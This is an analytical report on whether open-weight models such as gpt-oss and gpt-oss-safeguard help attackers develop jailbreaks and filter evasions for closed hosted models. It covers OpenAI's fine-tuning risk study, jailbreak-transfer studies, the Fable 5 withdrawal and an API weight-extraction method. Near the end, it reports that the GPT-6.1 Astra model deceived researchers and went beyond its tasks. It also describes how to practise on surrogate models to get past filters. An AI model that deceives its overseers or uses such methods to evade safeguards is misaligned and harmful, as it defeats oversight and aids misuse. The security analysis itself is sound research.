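*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main study. The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team then took the attacker's role, using the company's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding the answers it should give more often.

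1. The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.
2. To make a version as capable as possible in biology, they trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist biology problems. Some of these were laboratory protocols into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors, because spotting such errors was where gpt-oss trailed human experts most.
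3. To make a version for hacking, they trained the model to use a command line and a browser on 264 security exercises, and kept a harder set of exercises for the final test.
4. They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was usually the strongest of the open models, but often by a small margin. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's model. The extra training did little to improve hacking ability. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on the hardest exercises, and no model completed any of five simulated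 network attacks unaided.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" in both areas, so it concluded that a fine-tuned gpt-oss, which was generally weaker than o3, would be below it too. It also concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already download, since other open models came close in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

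The second conclusion is fairly robust to the study's main shortcut. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the three rival open models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The first conclusion is harder to check because it depends on OpenAI's threshold for "High". When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. METR reviewed only the method and was not asked whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

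The review led OpenAI to change its study more than its model. OpenAI received 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and acted on 11. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI responded by adding training data for the simulated attack, running new evaluations and making its reporting clearer. It had changed the model earlier, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving some of the biology data. OpenAI made those changes to limit the model's knowledge, which has no obvious bearing on its use as a surrogate.

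### Why the study couldn't have detected transfer

Wallace and colleagues used the version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking a hosted model or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. Comparing gpt-oss with that version shows whether an attacker would do better with the open model than with a completely jailbroken closed one.

This comparison assumes that attackers can already jailbreak o3 completely, in which case they don't need gpt-oss as a surrogate for attacking it. If they can't, the comparison overstates what they can currently do, and gpt-oss might help them get closer to a complete jailbreak. The study would produce the same numbers in both cases.

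If jailbreaks developed on gpt-oss also worked on o3, the consequences would be limited, because OpenAI considered o3 to be below "High" even without refusals. They would be more serious for ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that OpenAI launched on 17 July, between Altman's post and the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, so its safety depended much more on refusals, filters and monitoring. Testing the jailbreaks on ChatGPT agent would therefore have been more informative than testing them on o3, but the study describes neither test.

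Wallace and colleagues treated evaluation scores as the only thing that determines a model's marginal risk, and they listed this as a limitation. They noted that other factors might matter, such as how easily people can fine-tune or run a model and how often it makes things up. A model's usefulness for attacking other models would be another such factor.

OpenAI came closer to considering transfer when it rejected a reviewer's proposal to measure what someone could do with an open and a closed model together, using the open model for whatever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered almost all of the test questions, which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. It said the experiment would therefore reveal little about how well open models could "close the gaps" on real malicious tasks. The proposal probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because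 METR's list of its own urgent recommendations doesn't include it.

OpenAI's answer is partly reasonable, since a test without refusals leaves no gaps for the open model to fill. But the company could have used questions that its models do refuse. The exchange shows that OpenAI had considered, before the release, that an open model might make a closed one more useful to criminals. In the reviewer's scenario, though, the open model does the forbidden part of the work and the closed model's safeguards still work. With jailbreak transfer, the attacker gets the closed model to do the forbidden part, which is worse if the closed model is much more capable.

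The focus on fine-tuning goes back to OpenAI's comment to NTIA, which the model card quotes. OpenAI carried out its own advice thoroughly.

### The jailbreak tests in the model card

OpenAI also tested how well gpt-oss resists jailbreaks. It applied known jailbreak techniques from StrongREJECT, a public collection, to requests that its models should refuse, and used other models to grade the answers. It later ran the same test on gpt-oss-safeguard, two content-classification models it built from gpt-oss.

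Share of jailbreak attempts that failed to produce an unsafe answer, in percent, as OpenAI measured it:

| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini (hosted) | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 91.6 |
| Violence | 98.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 94.2 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 95.9 |
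| Sexual content | 98.9 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 96.3 |

The similar scores for gpt-oss and o4-mini don't show whether attacks transfer between them. OpenAI tested both models on the same existing prompts, which people had mostly developed on other systems, and both models resisted nearly all of them. To measure transfer, OpenAI would have had to search for new jailbreaks on gpt-oss and then try the successful ones on o4-mini.

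The results suggest that the models learned to refuse in similar ways, and the model card gives reasons to expect this. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3, including deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI also says that gpt-oss has a personality similar to that of ChatGPT's models.

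The card does report one clear difference. On a test in which a user tries to override the operator's standing instructions, gpt-oss-120b kept following those instructions 78.0% of the time and o4-mini 91.7%. OpenAI warned that businesses might therefore find it harder to use such instructions to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss than OpenAI does with o4-mini. This warning, like OpenAI's other advice about jailbreaks in the card, concerns people who deploy gpt-oss.

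The grade for gpt-oss is "not mentioned". OpenAI published a long account of its tests and listed the urgent recommendations it had rejected, so the omission of transfer suggests that it wasn't important to the release decision.

### What outside researchers have measured

The most direct evidence comes from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, who found that 70% of the 40 best attacks on gpt-oss-120b also drew seriously harmful answers from GPT-5. Their other results show why a private copy of the open model is useful for finding jailbreaks. The model refused every plain request in their test set, but the search for jailbreaks succeeded on 40% of harmful requests within ten attempts each, and on 90% within 100.

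The 70% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the search rewrites the final request as well as the conversation leading up to it. When the researchers sent gpt-oss-120b only the final request, 48% still got seriously harmful answers. Some of the success on GPT-5 may therefore come from milder requests that it would have answered without the conversation, but the researchers didn't report this check for GPT-5. Second, the attacks worked equally often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the experiment provides no evidence that gpt-oss is a better surrogate for OpenAI's models than for other companies'.

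Model family mattered more in the prompt-injection experiments by Hofer and colleagues. They computed attack strings on a small Qwen model, and the version designed to work across many tasks succeeded in 47.5% of cases on that model, 36.0% on a Qwen model eight times larger, and fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this pattern holds for other families, strings developed on gpt-oss would work better against GPT-5 than strings developed on Qwen. A direct test would compare gpt-oss with an unrelated open model of similar strength, using the same method and the same OpenAI targets.

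Soon after launching gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a public contest to find undisclosed vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, with prizes for the best entries. The topics included deception and sabotage, and Infosecurity Magazine listed severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility among the judging criteria. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner picked out as a favourite an entry that fooled the model with invented reasoning about its policies.

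*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) studies an attack with the same name as that entry and tests it on the gpt-oss models, o4-mini and the GPT-5 series. It uses these models partly because OpenAI had trained them to reason about safety policies. Researchers or attackers could examine the weakness in the gpt-oss models on their own computers and then check OpenAI's products for it.

### A content filter that anyone can study

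On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. The user gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls it an open-weight implementation of an approach developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that helps protect GPT-5, ChatGPT agent and the video generator Sora 2.

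To get dangerous help from a well-protected hosted model, an attacker may have to jailbreak the model and also get its answer past a filter. The attacker can practice both steps in private by using gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard as surrogates for the related hosted systems.

OpenAI's production filters differ from the published model in several ways. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out potentially relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. OpenAI can tighten its policies without retraining Safety Reasoner, and often uses stricter ones when it launches a product. Safety Reasoner is also somewhat more accurate. It scored 52.2% on a test that counts an answer as correct only if the model applies several policies correctly at once, compared with 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 43.6% for the smaller version.

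These differences should make attacks harder to transfer. An attacker who has found text that gets past gpt-oss-safeguard under a guessed policy still doesn't know whether the first classifiers would flag it, or what is in OpenAI's current policy. But if the two tools reason in similar ways, some tricks may work on both. OpenAI published no test of this.

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes robustness to jailbreaks as "less important" for these models because OpenAI recommends them only for internal use, where the public doesn't chat with them. OpenAI ran the tests in the table above in case people used the models as chatbots anyway. For worst-case misuse, it relied on the earlier fine-tuning study because it hadn't added any biological or cybersecurity data.

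That reasoning covers harmful answers from the classifier, but not attempts to fool it. A filter constantly reads text written by attackers, or by a model under their influence, so it needs to resist manipulation even if nobody talks to it directly. OpenAI's results are somewhat concerning. In a test of whether a user's message could hijack the model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51.2% of the time, down from 63.9% for the gpt-oss model it came from. The test simulated a chat, so it only roughly indicates how the model behaves as a filter.

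OpenAI described this drawback in 2019, when it published its detector for GPT-2's text. It didn't repeat the warning in 2025, although by then it had far more to protect. There may be a good reason, such as confidence in its other defences, but OpenAI didn't give one. The release's grade is "not mentioned".

OpenAI extended the project on 24 March 2026 with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI published the policies as prompts, without new weights, so attackers gained no new surrogate model for developing jailbreaks.

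### Zico Kolter's position

Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the 2023 study of transfer with Zou and colleagues, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns. According to the model card, a different body, the internal Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach "High".

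With Kolter in that post, OpenAI almost certainly recognized that gpt-oss might serve as a surrogate. But he could have understood how jailbreaks transfer and still approved the release. A year before he joined the board, he told Fortune that the findings were no reason to stop publishing powerful models.

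## When have attacks changed a release, and had any been transferred from an open model?

In the clearest case, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. In early 2024, OpenAI and Google restricted features of their APIs after researchers extracted part of a hosted model. In both cases the researchers attacked the hosted models directly, and nobody has said that they used an open-weight surrogate.

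### How the threat of jailbreaks shaped Fable 5

Anthropic had already limited the first version of Mythos in April 2026 because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic could see this danger without anyone jailbreaking the model. It staged the release by group of users in a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and later to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools.

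With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to offer a model of this class to everyone. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

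Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should then reach material that does little damage. The company also began keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, although it expected to lose business as a result.

The possibility of jailbreaks therefore influenced who could use which version, what the public version refused and how long Anthropic kept data, before anyone had reported a jailbreak. The company applied similar reasoning to biology. It later explained that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, so the company sent requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to a different model, even though this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

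Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent all jailbreaks, so it aimed to make the broadest ones very hard to produce and to catch attackers through monitoring. Transfer would weaken this part of the plan, because practicing on an open-weight model would let an attacker avoid some of that difficulty and monitoring, though not the classifiers. Anthropic didn't discuss this in its June statements.

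### From launch to withdrawal

A first claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 came soon after launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, and kept the model online.

Amazon's finding had a very different effect. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in launch week and found a way to get information about software vulnerabilities that the safeguards were supposed to block. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

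On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

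On Friday at about 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. Anthropic didn't comply. Shortly after 5 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use them. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

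Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Axios quoted a source close to Anthropic as saying the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

### Three accounts of the same day

The government blamed Anthropic's response as much as the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, also cites officials who called the controls a last resort after hours of talks. A senior official quoted in Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, criticized the company more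 harshly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to repair the flaw or pause access.

That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that a general rule of recalling models over such small flaws would stop almost every new launch in the industry.

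The two sides also disagree about timing. Officials say they spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to act, while a source familiar with the company says the 90-minute deadline came without any earlier warning of a national security threat.

An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It's unclear whether the government asked for the tests. Politico's source said officials had wanted feedback on the new model, but Fortune's sources said Jassy brought it up himself. They also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's.

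The jailbreak was probably not the government's only reason for the order. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that they had already approved. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the same jailbreak, but didn't know what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks said the dispute had nothing to do with the order.

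The model's abilities also mattered. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models on the market as national security threats because none exceeded the level set by Mythos. A similar jailbreak of a weaker model would probably not have led to export controls.

### Did Amazon use an open model to find the jailbreak?

Anthropic's statements suggest that Amazon's researchers worked directly on the hosted model. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic writes that they bypassed the safeguards by prompting Fable 5 itself, and it names no other model on which they might have developed the prompts.

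Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gives the most detailed independent description. Anthropic showed her Amazon's unpublished paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers put their requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, which are all closed Claude models from Anthropic. The technique may have worked on more than one of them, but the researchers queried each one directly.

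Neither source rules out earlier practice on an open model, but it would have been of little use. The technique was simple, and Amazon had plenty of access to the target models because it was one of the first Glasswing partners and offered Fable 5 through its own cloud service.

An open-weight model family does appear in the dispute, but as evidence of how much Fable 5 added to what other models could already do. Anthropic gave other models the same vulnerabilities and found that several less capable ones could identify them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi family. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

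Anthropic claimed that other models would do the same work without a jailbreak. They didn't refuse, so there was no safeguard for an attack to defeat. This comparison is easy to confuse with transfer, particularly since Axios reported Anthropic as arguing that the jailbreak "could be achieved with other models".

Security specialists made much the same argument in public. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 of them had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories pointed out that professionals already used other models, including open ones, to look for flaws in software. They had not read Amazon's paper, and Moussouris had read it at Anthropic's request, so their support doesn't settle how serious the finding was. The letter does suggest that people who work in security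 saw the open models as alternatives to Fable 5 and didn't need to use them to attack it.

The grade for the withdrawal is "not mentioned" because the government and Anthropic both gave reasons for their actions, and neither cited transfer. That isn't surprising, since someone deciding whether to withdraw a hosted model mainly needs to know what a jailbreak unlocks and how quickly the developer can block it. Which model the attacker used to develop the jailbreak matters more to someone deciding whether to publish that model.

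### The conditions of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick also confirmed this, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July.

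The model returned with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also says the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any attempt to fix the problem would make the model less useful to defenders.

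The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier resists someone who adapts to it. In Google's tests on Gemini, for example, old attacks mostly failed on the newer model, while new ones aimed at it often succeeded. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

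The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company has described four:

1. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them.
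2. It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

The first commitment could lead to transfer affecting a future release decision. Government testers with early access could try attacks developed on current open models and tell Anthropic before launch if any worked. Anthropic doesn't say that the testers will do this.

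### Would a transferred jailbreak count as more serious?

Anthropic thought the dispute had escalated partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. It drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version shortly after Fable 5 returned. As Anthropic describes it, a jailbreak receives a score on four questions:

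| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other available tools do as much | It gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
| How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack? | Skilled prompting and many tries | One or two tries |
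| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question automatically gets level 0. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, its scale would probably put the jailbreak that led to the recall at level 0. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, although its tests of other models are a reasonable basis for it.

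No question is specifically about transfer. The second question covers the range of attacks that a jailbreak enables, so a prompt that works on five companies' models scores no higher than one that works only on Fable 5. That makes sense for a company deciding how urgently to repair its own product, but less sense for a standard the whole industry is supposed to share, since a repair by one company would leave the other four exposed.

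An open surrogate could still raise the score on the fourth question by making a jailbreak easier to find, but it might lower the score on the first. Anthropic measures the help a jailbreak gives against the tools available at the time, and gives the software flaw Log4Shell as an example. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

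By the same logic, publishing a strong open-weight model makes jailbreaks of closed models look less serious, because attackers could use the open model instead. This is correct for tasks the open model can do. For tasks it can't do, attackers still need the closed model, and the open one may help them jailbreak it. The scale measures the severity of one jailbreak after someone has found it, so it can't show how many more people will find jailbreaks once they have a new surrogate.

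### The API changes of 2024

The 2024 case began with *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which showed that ordinary queries could recover the weights of a closed model's final layer. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Another, Eric Wallace of OpenAI, was later the first author of OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss.

The method relies on a language model's final layer, a matrix called **W**. At each step, the model represents the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, and **W** turns this list into a score for each of the *l* pieces of text that could come next. Usually, *h* is much smaller than *l*. In the largest of the first Llama models, for example, *h* was 8,192 and *l* was 32,000.

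If someone collects the scores from *n* different prompts in a matrix **Q**, then **Q** = **W** · **H**, where **H** contains the model's *n* internal lists. **Q** can't contain more than *h* independent directions, however many prompts they use. Once *n* is larger than *h*, counting these directions gives *h*, the model's width. A standard decomposition of **Q** then gives **W**, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

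This worked on all five OpenAI models that the team had permission to attack. Extracting the whole final layer cost about $4 for the small model ada and $12 for babbage. The team estimated that doing the same for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but measured only their width, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish them.

Users of hosted models can't normally see all the models' scores, so the attack needed two API features. Logprobs gave users the probabilities of the most likely next pieces of text, and logit bias let them make chosen pieces more or less likely. The team told the affected companies in December 2023. According to its blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google made changes after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of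 the two features together, which made the attack considerably more expensive but didn't entirely prevent it.

A forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, provides some independent confirmation of OpenAI's change. A user noticed that from 3 March the setting still affected which words the model chose but no longer changed the probabilities it returned. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced this, as the March entries in its *Changelog* cover other features. But it indirectly acknowledged the problem by approving the experiment, checking the results and having an employee among the authors. The only evidence for Google's change is the researchers' own account, but most of them worked for Google.

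The stolen layer could not serve as a surrogate, because an attacker cannot run a single layer as a chatbot, remove its refusals or use it alone to calculate which prompt changes would make the full model comply. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract a second layer. They wrote that having the first "might improve other attacks against that model" but did not test this.

Still, the two companies gave up some useful functions to protect a small part of their models. Developers used logit bias, for example, to keep a model's output to a fixed format. The companies may have wanted to protect trade secrets, to make attacks harder, or both. Carlini and colleagues note that AI companies cite competition and safety as reasons to keep such details private.

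Google published the full weights of the first Gemma, which it had built with Gemini's research and data, at roughly the time it was restricting its API to protect one layer of a hosted model. The two decisions are consistent, because the API attack revealed exact details of a commercial product, while Gemma was a separate and much smaller model that Google chose to share. But Gemma would have been more useful than that layer to an attacker looking for jailbreaks, because it is a complete model that answers and refuses requests.

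### Other delays and restrictions

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, for reasons that seem unrelated to outside attacks. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, which is dangerous even without an attacker.

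The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The request fits the policy an official had described to Axios in June, under which any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Under that policy, the request would have been based on the model's abilities, and it isn't known whether jailbreaks also played a part.

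Meta delayed Muse Spark's API while it worked on the model's resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI said it delayed gpt-oss a second time to run more safety tests, but the tests it published concerned fine-tuning rather than jailbreaks.

| Model | What changed | Main reason given or reported | Origin of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models from OpenAI and Google, 2024 | API features restricted | Researchers could extract the final layer | Queries to the hosted models |
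| Mythos, April 2026 | Access for selected organisations only | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | No attack involved |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | API held back | Weakness to multi-turn jailbreaks | Meta's tests on its own model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Both withdrawn, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier | A jailbreak, and Anthropic's response to it | Prompts to Fable 5, with no surrogate named |
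| GPT-5.6, 2026 | First release limited to vetted partners | A government request | Not known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release cancelled | Deception and actions beyond its tasks | No outside attack reported |

These cases don't include every decision that attacks have affected. The Fable 5 dispute became public because the government intervened after launch, when customers were already using the model. If Anthropic had discovered the same jailbreak a week earlier and delayed the launch to train a new classifier, outsiders might never have heard about it. A delay caused by a transferred attack could easily have gone unnoticed too.

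### Tests with attacks from elsewhere

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its own staff, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. In its posts about the model's withdrawal and return, Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these testers developed attacks on open models first.

OpenAI tried public jailbreaks on o4-mini, and Meta tried them on Muse Spark. These were transferred attacks in a loose sense, but such tests don't show whether a particular open model endangers a closed one.

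### What researchers and companies keep private

Outsiders can't check much of this evidence because the people who had it kept it private or deleted it. When Moussouris wrote about Amazon's paper, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers who attacked OpenAI's models in the 2024 extraction study deleted the data from that attack.

Anthropic has published a long list of what its classifiers are meant to block and allow, from ransomware to routine debugging. An attacker can learn something from the list, but far less than from practising on a copy of the classifiers. OpenAI went further and published a classifier model itself, gpt-oss-safeguard.

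A jailbreak can be worth keeping secret even if it works on only one model. On Anthropic's scale, such a jailbreak is less severe if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. Transfer is a further reason for secrecy, because publication could expose several companies at once. It is also a reason to warn them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues sent their findings to several services that their attack didn't work on, in case a variant would. Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 include telling the government about significant jailbreaks, but not telling other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

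## Why is transfer so seldom given as a reason?

The best-documented explanation is that developers who release open weights worry more about malicious fine-tuning than about jailbreak transfer. They can also argue that attackers already have plenty of models to practise on, although this argument is weak when the open model is closely related to one the developer sells. Developers may also think transfer is too unreliable to matter, leave it out because most of the harm falls on other companies, or consider it without saying so publicly. The public record counts against some of these explanations, but it can't show what developers discussed privately.

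### Malicious fine-tuning is the larger worry

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, so a publisher has to assume that criminals will be able to use all of its capabilities. *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report on open weights, cites an experiment that removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 without reducing the model's performance. A jailbreak developed on the same model might not work on a hosted one. NTIA thought that modifying an open model may be more plausible for hackers than getting around a closed model's safeguards.

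Work on the risks of open weights follows the same priority. The research agenda in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) deals mainly with harmful tampering and with ways to learn how people use open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, name four misuse risks:

- Developers can't see what people do with the model.
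- Well-resourced criminals face lower barriers.
- People can strip out the safety features.
- Nobody can enforce labels on what the model produces.

The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which develops the GLM models. The closest it comes to discussing transfer is a warning that flaws in an open model, including weaknesses to adversarial attack, spread to the applications people build on it. Google's 2024 comment to NTIA made the same point and went no further.

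Fine-tuning also becomes more worrying as open models improve. On a test of tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other open models did about as well. Someone who can get nearly the same help from a downloaded model has little reason to jailbreak a hosted one.

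That reply fails when a closed model is far ahead of open ones, as US officials thought Anthropic's Mythos was in June 2026. An open model that can't do a dangerous task may still help someone jailbreak a closed model that can, and fine-tuning the open model would not reveal this. A developer can also count both risks. It makes sense to test for fine-tuning first because it is the greater danger, but that is a weak reason to leave transfer out of a long list of risks.

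Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, gave an unusually clear account of such a decision in July 2026, after publishing the weights of its model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that it mainly asked whether Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking. The company cites the study by Zou and colleagues as research that was possible only with access to open weights, so its grade is "used as an argument for openness".

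### Other surrogates already exist

Thinking Machines was applying the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open models, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps. None of the seven was about attacks on closed models, but the method suits that threat well.

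| Step | Question | Applied to jailbreak transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Someone develops jailbreaks on the new open model and uses them against a hosted one |
| Existing risk | How much of this could happen anyway? | Attackers have older surrogates, and jailbreaks that need no surrogate |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | The hosted model's refusals, filters and monitoring |
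| Marginal risk | How much does the new model add? | The extra attacks that succeed because of the new surrogate |
| Ease of defence | How easily can defenders respond? | The provider can retrain the hosted model or add filters once it knows of an attack |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | How alike the surrogates are, and how attackers and providers will adapt |

The argument that other surrogates already exist belongs to the second step, and its strength depends on the fourth. For example, suppose attackers have five open-weight surrogates, and each has an independent 10% chance of yielding a jailbreak that works on a particular hosted model. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, which leaves a 41.0% chance that at least one works.

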